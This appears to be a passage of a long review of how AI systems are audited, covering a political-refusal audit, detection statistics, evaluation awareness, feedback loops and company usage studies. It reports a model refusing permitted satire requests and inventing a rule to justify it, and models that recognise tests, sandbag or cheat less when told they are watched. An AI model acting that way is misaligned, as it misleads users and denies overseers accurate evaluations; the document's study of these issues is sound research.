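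The Board's explanation does not fit Taiwan well. Taiwan protects criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. Models may refuse when a subject is contentious, whatever the local law, which could also explain some of the refusals about China.

The audit also found models giving false reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping. When it refused one against Turkey's president, the reason it gave was a rule covering any political figure in any country. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal could not have known that the rule did not exist. The Board found out by changing the name and asking again, without access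 to the model's activations.

When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the government was restrictive. Many of these answers may have been warnings about the user's safety rather than approval of the government, since 133 of the 232 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. This interpretation is tentative because it relies on the reasons that the models gave for their own answers.

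The Board says it cannot determine why the models refused. Its two groups of places differ in more than their laws. The web probably contains far more English-language satire of Trump than of Cambodia's king, and a model could have learned its pattern of refusals from that difference alone. Companies may also have trained their models to avoid legal trouble. Meta funds the Board through a trust, and one of the ten models is Meta's, though the Board says Meta had no part in the research.

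Asking only in English removed one source of variation, but it also hid any differences between languages. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition of democracy.

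### How many tests it takes to see a rare behaviour

The Board was looking for something common, and a few hundred requests per model were enough to find it. Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, and an auditor runs n independent tests, then

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, so p is 0.0001. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests. (A handy approximation is n = 3/p.)

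An audit that finds no cases of a behaviour can therefore miss one that occurs many times a day. If 30,000 tests find no cases, the auditor can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A service with a billion conversations a day could still have nearly 100,000 cases daily. The Board's 13,524 responses come to about 1,350 per model, which would give a 13 per cent chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses from any one model. The true chance would probably be lower, because repeating one question five times does not give five independent samples of what people ask.

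Auditors need far fewer tests if they know where to look. Suppose the behaviour arises only in conversations about medication, which make up 1 per cent of the total, and occurs in 1 in 100 of those. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 300 tests about medication give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. But auditors may not know to ask about medication. If the behaviour appears only late in long conversations, or only in Turkish, no number of single questions in English will find it.

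### Personal results, silent updates and terms of service

One objection to external audits is that there may be no standard output to test. A chatbot's answers can depend on its estimate of the user's age or income, and the Board's requests weren't tied to any particular user. Auditors can add invented user histories to their questions, but the number of tests soon becomes unmanageable. Six yes-or-no traits make 64 kinds of user, and running the Board's full set of tests for each would take 896,000 requests instead of 14,000. Auditors therefore have to choose the few traits they think matter, or recruit volunteers and give up some control.

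Companies can also change a system during or after the audit. Rahwan and colleagues note that upgrades designers send out after release can change a system's behaviour. The Board therefore recorded the exact version of each model and warned that its findings may not hold for later ones. Its version of Claude Sonnet dates from September 2025, and by November 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Auditors could detect unannounced changes by repeating the same questions every month and looking for sudden shifts in the answers. But if the questions are public, the company can train its model to answer them well, so auditors need to keep some of them secret.

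Legal risk discourages some audits. Researchers who create automated accounts may have to use false identities, which some platforms' terms of service forbid. According to Rahwan and colleagues, it was unclear in 2019 whether breaking such terms could lead to civil or criminal penalties, for example under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States. They also warn that a company might sue researchers whose findings damaged its reputation. The Board used ordinary commercial APIs, which require no false identities but give access only to models that companies sell in this way. Researchers can't use them to study a social media feed, which is one reason some want a legal right of access.

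### Models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes tell, from the wording or the setting, that they are being tested. O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, explains that this can spoil the result because a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or may appear safer and more cooperative than it is. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

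How much a model's awareness of being tested matters depends on what it thinks the test measures. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The models were acting as agents on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look good. Telling them they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured changed the results substantially, and the correct objective and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

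In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is consistent with the OpenAI result, because the added line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

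These findings mean that a test can make a model look better or worse than it is in use, and an auditor may not know which. Privileged access does not remove this difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warned in May 2026 that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The Institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that this was already happening, in some respects faster than the Institute had anticipated.

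Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, concludes that external evaluators need access to a model's internals. With that access, evaluators could look for signs that the model has recognised a test even when its written reasoning does not mention one. They could also steer its activations during the test, as evaluators did with Claude Mythos Preview. On this view, testing from outside cannot replace examining a model's internals, at least for judging whether a capable model is deceiving its testers.

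In many audits, the system is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. A request for a limerick about a king looks much like something a user might send. A feed algorithm that only predicts clicks does not reason about why an account exists, though a company could program it to treat suspicious accounts differently. Volunteers who record their ordinary use avoid the problem almost entirely, since they are not staging a test. Their records also include what they typed or clicked next, which an auditor who writes all the questions never sees.

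## The case for studying people and machines as one system

The Oversight Board could trace a refusal to a single name because it kept the rest of the request the same. A test like that ends with the answer, so it leaves out the feedback loop between people and machines that follows. Pedreschi et al. and Tsvetkova et al. believe that many of AI's effects on society arise from such feedback, and that even a complete account of people and machines separately would not be enough to predict those effects.

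Pedreschi and colleagues study recommender systems and call the mutual influence between these systems and their users coevolution. They accept that librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before AI, but recommenders do so faster and far more often, and they leave a record of suggestions and responses. Tsvetkova and colleagues instead study machines that act alongside people, such as trading programs, social media bots and Wikipedia's automated editors. They call for a new sociology of humans and machines.

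### Outcomes that neither side explains

High-frequency trading programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, they usually make trading cheaper and correct wrong prices quickly. But most of them react in similar ways to the same public information, so their trades are more alike than those of human traders. If a price drop prompts one program to sell, it may prompt many others, and their sales push the price down further. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. The programs made the crash worse, though they did not cause it. An engineer testing any one program alone might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how similar the programs were.

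Wikipedia's bots are mostly programs that follow simple rules, and they make a disproportionate share of edits. Some pairs of bots have undone each other's work for long periods, usually as a side effect of routine maintenance. When ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism, stopped working for a time, other bots, editors with semi-automatic tools and people editing by hand still removed the vandalism, but more slowly. They were all looking for it in different ways. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that regulators should pay attention to the diversity of machines in a system as well as to each machine.

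A machine that looks worse by itself can improve the result for a group. In coordination experiments, people in a network had to find a solution that suited everyone, and they could get stuck. Bots that sometimes acted at random, placed in central positions, helped the groups finish sooner. They also reduced deadlocks between people who were not dealing with a bot directly. Conversely, in a mathematical model that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, a recommender with perfect knowledge of users' tastes quickly narrowed their interests, whereas some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing.

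These cases support the claim that studying people or machines alone is not enough, but they do not make the outcomes predictable. To predict them, researchers need to work out what happens when a system keeps learning from people it has already influenced.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay the loan. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is about. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data would be the same whichever model a company used. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. Each round of retraining then works as follows:

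new θ = the parameters with the smallest average error on D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller average error on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest average error when each model is judged on the data that people would produce if the company used that model.

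A small invented example shows how retraining can reach a stable model. A music service predicts how much its listeners like jazz, on some numerical scale. Without the service, the average would be 1. But the service plays more jazz when it predicts a higher liking, and people grow fonder of what they hear:

average taste = 1 + 0.5 × last prediction

The service starts by predicting 0 and observes an average taste of 1. It retrains and predicts 1, which raises taste to 1.5. The next two rounds raise it to 1.75 and 1.875, and the gap between the prediction and 2 halves each round. At 2, the prediction looks perfectly accurate and retraining changes nothing, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

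The outcome depends on the model's influence, which is 0.5 here. If it were 1.5, the same steps would give 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and the predictions would keep growing until they reached the end of the scale. A stable prediction would still exist at −2, but retraining would move the predictions away from it. If the influence were exactly 1, the prediction would rise by 1 in every round and there would be no stable prediction.

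People may also do the opposite of what a model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a high prediction always produces a low outcome and vice versa, so repeated retraining makes the model alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation service could behave like this if drivers filled a road because it was predicted to be clear, then avoided it once the service predicted a jam.

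Their general result is that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε (epsilon) limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The other two numbers describe the error as a function of the parameters, which can be pictured as a bowl with the best model at its lowest point. γ (gamma) is the bowl's minimum upward curvature, and β (beta) limits how quickly its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. In the jazz example, with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the influence must be less than 1. Retraining can fail to settle if the influence is at or above the threshold, or at any level of influence if the bowl is flat in places. The error of a large neural network does not have this bowl shape, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining a chatbot or a modern feed algorithm will settle.

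### Why an accurate model may still have changed people

Once the music service has settled at 2, an auditor who compares its predictions with listeners' tastes will find no error. She would find the same result if listeners had always liked jazz at 2 and the service had no influence on them. A single snapshot cannot distinguish these two cases, even though the service is responsible for half of the measured taste in the first. More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can actively shape what people do and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

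The auditor could learn more from the history of the service, since tastes of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in successive rounds would suggest that something was raising them. Better still, she could run an experiment in which the service treats a random group of listeners as if it predicted 0 for them, and see whether their taste falls to 1 or stays at 2.

In the jazz example, the stable model is also the optimal one. The two differ when a model can reduce its error by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to viewers of football videos. Suppose that, without any recommendation, 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would watch a video. A group's viewing rises by one percentage point for every four points the model's prediction for that group is above 50 per cent, and falls by one point for every four points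 it is below. Predictions of 63.3 and 36.7 per cent are stable, because the groups then watch at those rates.

If the model instead predicts 70 and 30 per cent, the groups will watch at rates of 65 and 35 per cent, so both predictions are wrong. But the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.232 to 0.230, because individual choices are easier to guess in a group where 65 per cent watch than in one where 63.3 per cent do. These predictions are optimal, so a company that searched for the lowest error in actual use could drive the groups further apart than one that just retrained its model. Perdomo and colleagues prove, under similar assumptions about the error, that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence is weak.

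### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In police software, a feedback loop can also distort what the system observes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines programs that use records of past crime to assign patrols. Officers mostly discover crime in the places they patrol, and those discoveries are added to the records used to assign the next patrols.

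The researchers first modelled this as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of that colour. When the two areas have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck, so the police can't learn from the records that the areas are alike. When the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, every patrol eventually goes to B. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, about 52 per cent would go there.

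Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379), using estimates of actual drug use based on public health data. By those estimates, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but in the simulation it came to receive all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported, with the same weight as those that officers discovered, reduced the error but did not remove it.

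Their correction is to throw away some of the discoveries. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the program ignores 90 per cent of the crimes that officers find there, and only 10 per cent of those they find in B. With the same crime rate λ in both areas, the chance of adding a record on a given day is then

area A: 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ
area B: 0.1 × λ × 0.9 = 0.09λ

With this change, extra patrols no longer produced extra records, and the urn settled at the correct proportions. The researchers also tested PredPol, a program used by the Los Angeles police and other forces, by simulating a year of its use 300 times. Its allocations varied wildly between runs without the correction; with it, they still fluctuated, but around the right level.

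The repair treats PredPol as a black box. It filters the data going in and needs only the program's predicted crime rates, which determine the chance of a patrol in each area. PredPol's formula is short and published, but nobody could find the fault from the formula alone, without knowing how the police collect their data. This is good evidence for studying the whole loop. A serious limitation is that the simulation assumes officers find crime, and residents report it, at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption and warn that their correction might not work if the assumption is false.

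### People who take on a model's bias

Researchers can use laboratory experiments to measure how people react instead of assuming it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

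The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If 53 per cent of answers are "more sad" and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which ones, a model makes the fewest mistakes by classifying every set as "more sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a network on random answers with the same 53 per cent share, and it classified every set as more sad. When they trained one on correct answers and switched 3 per cent of them, its bias stayed at 3 per cent.

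A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers were mainly interested in the first answer, given before people saw the network's answer for that set. The group had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before any exposure to the network. Over the 300 sets, the figure averaged 56.3 per cent, and it rose as the session went on. The participants had absorbed the network's bias into their own judgement and were not just copying its answers.

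Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or received a false description of where the answers came from:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change | No significant change |

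Both the network's more extreme answers and the label "AI" therefore contributed to the effect. A researcher who examined only the network would miss the label's influence.

In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that always gave the correct figure reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they answered before seeing its estimate. One that exaggerated the figure made them exaggerate too. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both had influenced them equally. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much a system has affected them.

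Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed white men. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs of people of different races and sexes, looked at some of the generated pictures, and chose again. The share who chose the white man rose from 32 to 38 per cent. It did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

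*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. In the hiring experiments it describes, people who worked with a moderately biased model followed its racial preferences almost exactly, and they resisted only when the bias was extreme.

Glickman and Sharot never trained a second network on judgments from people the first had influenced, so they did not complete the loop. They also do not know how long the effect lasts. People who judged the faces without help started out biased and largely corrected themselves within the session, so a bias learned from a machine might fade too, or daily use might keep renewing it.

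### Loops involving generative AI

The loss of diversity in language models trained on machine-written text is one form of model collapse. According to *Model Collapse* (2026), researchers have so far seen such deterioration mainly in experiments.

A model's output can also affect its later answers without retraining, which creates a faster loop. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and their own earlier text may be among the results. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's answers become less varied once even one of the documents it retrieves is its own work. The models also cited their own texts more often than the original sources, even after the researchers allowed for differences in quality. The study simulated this loop, but the AI-written text that could feed it already exists, since AI now produces about as many newly published articles as people do.

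Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask whether a chatbot and its users could talk each other into a false belief. In their mathematical model, each user makes noisy measurements of some quantity and also listens to the chatbot, which has learned from all the users. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each of N − 1 users and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot. The group is certain to miss the truth, however much evidence it gathers, if

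(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

As in the jazz example, a loop with a strength above 1 amplifies itself. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to pass that threshold. The danger may be smaller than this suggests, because Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If a chatbot did the same, so that all its users together counted as much as one person, the group would go wrong only if users trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

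Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower after some new versions came out, but increased after others. A new version may also attract different users or suit different tasks, so the drops are consistent with a loop but do not establish that one exists.

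Evidence from a forecasting website points the other way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions from Metaculus, where people estimate the probability of future events. The models tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Someone who consults all three for independent opinions therefore gains little. Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but only as much as one would expect from people learning the truth as events unfolded.

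This result is weak evidence that people resist the models' influence. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and were more accurate than any of the models. The second measurement also came soon after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Spiro compared the forecasts with answers from later models, which nobody could have consulted at the time.

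Mixed groups of people and AI may also be more resilient than groups of AI alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises an experiment in which participants revised one another's stories. The AI-only groups lost diversity, while the mixed groups kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. A forecast based on how AI agents behave among themselves could therefore overstate how much diversity will be lost once people are involved.

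### The objection to simulations and the data that would answer it

Most results about complete loops come from simulations or equations, so they depend on the researchers' assumptions. Pedreschi and colleagues concede that simulations rest on "heavy assumptions" and may not reflect the real world. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, assume that using the same model at two times produces the same data, but listeners who have heard jazz every day for a year may not react to it as they did in the first week. Qiu and colleagues simulated people with 100 AI agents and told the agents how far to trust an authority. The agents' opinions converged, but real users might have argued, lost interest or asked someone else.

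Matching a simulation to real data does not fully solve this problem. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, point out that many different settings of a simulation can reproduce the same facts, so a good match may not identify the mechanism. One recent attempt, *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), fits a model of people and chatbots sharing an archive to Wikipedia data from before and after ChatGPT. The model predicts healthy growth if AI contributes a moderate share of the content, and collapse if AI dominates. The Wikipedia data show AI content accelerating, but they cannot confirm the predicted collapse because none has happened.

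Experiments avoid some of these assumptions but are usually too short. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that neither the person nor the machine adapted in 23 of them. Both sides adapted to each other in only seven. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that studies need to follow an interaction over many rounds. They cite an experiment in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control, some with automatic braking or steering. The researchers recorded who gave way in each round and continued after they switched off the assistance. This showed effects on how people returned each other's concessions that a measure of immediate driving performance would have missed.

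The reply to the objection is therefore to collect better data about real systems. Existing datasets usually contain people's choices but not the recommendations that came before them. Pedreschi and colleagues ask for records that cover three things at every turn of the loop:

- what the system showed each person
- how each person reacted
- when the company retrained the system, and on which data.

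With the first two records, a researcher studying the music service could compare listeners' tastes after different predictions and estimate the influence of 0.5. The third would show when each new round began and whether the service had learned from choices it had already influenced. The researcher could then calculate where retraining would lead and check the forecast against the next round. The records would have to cover months or years, because effects can outlast their cause, as when people on X kept following accounts that its algorithm had led them to. Studies that follow chatbot users need similarly long records.

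Even complete records would leave some doubt about causes. If a famous jazz album came out in the same month as a new version of the model, listeners' taste for jazz and the model's predictions of it would rise together even if the service had no influence. A company could test for that influence by keeping a random group of listeners on the old version. That would work for tastes that people form alone, but a traffic jam or a market crash affects both groups, so researchers would have to compare whole towns or markets, and there are far fewer of those than individual users.

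Outsiders can use browser extensions and data donation to record what some people saw and did, but not when a company retrained its model or which data it used. Only the companies can combine all the records, and they can also decide which users get which version.

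## The case for measurement by the companies that run the systems

People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day when OpenAI studied its use in 2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The 13,524 responses in the Oversight Board's audit equal about half a second of that traffic. Supporters of measurement by companies begin with this difference in scale. A company can draw a random sample from almost everything its users type, while outsiders have to invent questions or find volunteers.

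A behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would turn up about 100 times in a random sample of a million. These are real conversations rather than staged tests that the model might recognise. The company also knows which version of the model gave each answer, so it can compare what people did before and after a release. It can survey users and match their answers to their usage records. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links a survey to usage data and finds that people's expectations and experiences of AI vary with how they use Claude.

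Supporters also argue that companies can measure how people use their systems without exposing anyone. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cough would probably not want strangers to read the conversation. But a researcher studying health advice needs to know only how many people ask such questions and what the chatbot tends to tell them. "We share patterns, not people," OpenAI says of Signals, its public programme of usage data.

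### How Anthropic's system works

Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how the tool turns conversations into statistics, which a researcher could use to learn, for example, what health advice people ask for.

1. The tool draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
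2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the researcher's questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. For the man with the cough, it might write "The user asks whether a persistent cough needs a doctor." Other facets are multiple-choice, or are numbers that ordinary code can compute, such as how many messages the user sent.
3. A program turns each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then sorts the embeddings into groups, called clusters. Multiple-choice and numeric answers need only a tally.
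4. Claude writes a name and a short description for each cluster, leaving out details that could identify anyone.
5. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It merges some small clusters to reach the minimum.
6. Before outsiders see the results, Anthropic's staff read every name and description.

No one at Anthropic reads the underlying conversations when using the tool for research.

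The sorting in the third step uses a standard method called K-means. The program picks a number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. This reduces the following sum:

sum over all answers of (distance from the answer to its cluster's centre)²

A small sum means the clusters are compact, but a compact cluster can still cover more than one subject. The program may split a request between two clusters if Claude describes it in two ways, and it may put several rare requests into one cluster. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using multiple-choice facets to measure how common something is, and clusters to find out what each category contains.

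When Anthropic checked the original system by hand, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. In a study of 250,000 conversations, that would be about 7,500, which is tolerable for a broad picture of what people talk about. But the check covered only facets about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic did not validate facets in which Claude judges its own behaviour or the user's feelings, and it warns researchers not to cite the accuracy figures for those. Topic results are also imperfect, because each conversation goes into a single cluster and about 10 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

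### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's 2025 study covered about a million conversations. The company removed personal information, then used its models to sort the messages into categories the researchers had chosen beforehand. According to Harvard's D3, the researchers saw only the categories, not the text. To relate use to people's jobs or demographics, they relied on an outside vendor that held the data and ran only queries approved in advance. According to UNU, these queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

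The main finding was that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent of consumer use over the period studied. Fixed categories suit this kind of comparison because their definitions stay the same from month to month. Anthropic's clusters are better for finding uses that nobody thought to list.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are hard to combine, even when both describe work. *Where can AI be used* (2026) compares their methods with Microsoft's. All three companies used a language model to match conversations to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. Anthropic matched them to specific tasks, while OpenAI and Microsoft matched them to broader activities. OpenAI then reported its results at an even broader level.

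OpenAI has since published more data in *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Over that time, writing fell from 34 to 21 per cent of requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 per cent, and help with coding has fallen to 4.6 per cent.

These are shares of a total that may have changed. If people now send more than 1.6 times as many messages as in July 2024, they ask for more writing than they did then, even though its share has fallen. The shares also don't show whether existing users changed their habits or new users arrived with different ones. The Signals data cover only accounts that individuals manage, so if a team moved its coding to a company account, that work would no longer be counted. According to a companion article, UNU's *What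 over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 study left out business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had not logged in, and it inferred gender from names.

One company's users are also a poor guide to another's. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, according to the comparison of company reports in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure for ChatGPT is 4.6 per cent, and the differences between the categories are too small to explain the gap.

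### Three outside studies of Claude's users

Companies choose which questions to study with their data. In 2026 Anthropic tried letting three outside groups choose instead: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) believes that no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies of its usage data.

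The contracts let Anthropic review the work, but it could object only to protect users' privacy, its confidential information and the accuracy of the research, or to keep out information that would help people break its rules. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. They wrote their facets, tried them on the public conversations in WildChat, and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then approved the final version, and the company ran it on Claude's data. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and tallies, and had about 60 days to analyse them.

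Anthropic withheld a small part of the results:

| Group | Source of conversations | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet that Anthropic removed entirely, because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

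Stanford's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), used 17 facets to study how people divide work with Claude. Earlier research suggested that people mostly keep consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo) for themselves. The paper found such tasks in more than half of conversations, most often when people sought professional guidance on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common but often useful, because people who saw a poor first attempt then said more clearly what they wanted. These figures are shares of conversations, so someone who opens ten a day counts ten times as much as someone who opens one.

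The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back where it refused or disagreed. Cheerful people may draw warmer answers from Claude, or warm answers may cheer people up, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The finding also depends on the kind of facet that Anthropic has not validated. Claude judged both sides of each conversation, so its judgment of one side could have influenced its judgment of the other.

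METR wants to know how much time coding agents save. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, and Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming. The calculation is simple:

speed-up = Claude's estimate of the time without AI ÷ actual time with AI

METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. But estimates can be perfectly correlated with the real times and still be too high. If Claude always guessed twice the real time, every speed-up would come out twice as large as it should. METR's preliminary finding that newer models save more time than older ones would still hold, because the error would affect both equally, unless people had started bringing newer models the kinds of task on which Claude's guesses are most inflated. In early December 2026, Anthropic's page on the pilot still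 listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished.

The pilot was more independent than a company report, though Anthropic kept a good deal of control. It picked groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, and had the final say over which results to share. It also asked for corrections to the drafts, which it says concerned only the descriptions of the tool. Anthropic has published the clusters and tallies, so anyone can now examine them.

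Even the partners may not have known exactly what was missing. According to *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, Anthropic removed fewer than 5 per cent of conversations because they broke its usage policies. Anthropic says that it shared most descriptions of misuse and held back only those that explained how users got round its safeguards. The gap is about the same size in both accounts, but if the paper is right, Stanford's percentages cover only permitted uses, whereas if Anthropic is right, they also include most of the misuse. Someone studying misuse would need to know which account is correct.

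### The attempt to identify users

Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the results before publishing them. The lab had two weeks, the full set of clusters, and $1,000 in Claude credit, with the offer of more. Under Anthropic's broad definition of a breach, the lab would have succeeded if it had shown that a named person had discussed their bankruptcy with Claude, inferred that someone had a serious illness, learned a secret about a small congregation, or discovered a company's unannounced plans.

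The lab could not identify any user or cause any of these harms. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, but plans to change how Claude writes descriptions and to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

This is good evidence that the published results are safe from a competent attacker with limited time. It is weaker evidence about future attacks, because attackers will have better AI and more public information to combine with the data, and Anthropic cannot take back what it has released. The test also did not cover how Anthropic stores and handles the conversations themselves.

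Larger minimum cluster sizes keep rare behaviour out of published results. If clusters in a sample of 250,000 conversations had to contain at least 500, nothing rarer than 1 in 500 could form a cluster of its own. A behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in that sample, and readers would never learn of it, though the company could still search its own records for it. Access to data at full scale therefore helps the company find rare behaviour much more than it helps outsiders.

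### Errors that nobody can check

Anthropic acknowledges that the tool's results depend on the wording of each question, and that a badly worded question is hard to notice because nobody reads the conversations. Its own researchers revise their questions over several weeks to deal with this. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had practised on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

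A question can also force Claude to give an answer that the conversation doesn't support. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet for each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, since people read sitting down. The consequences are worse when Claude must identify what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing". It will find some small fault, and the results will suggest that most conversations contain a problem.

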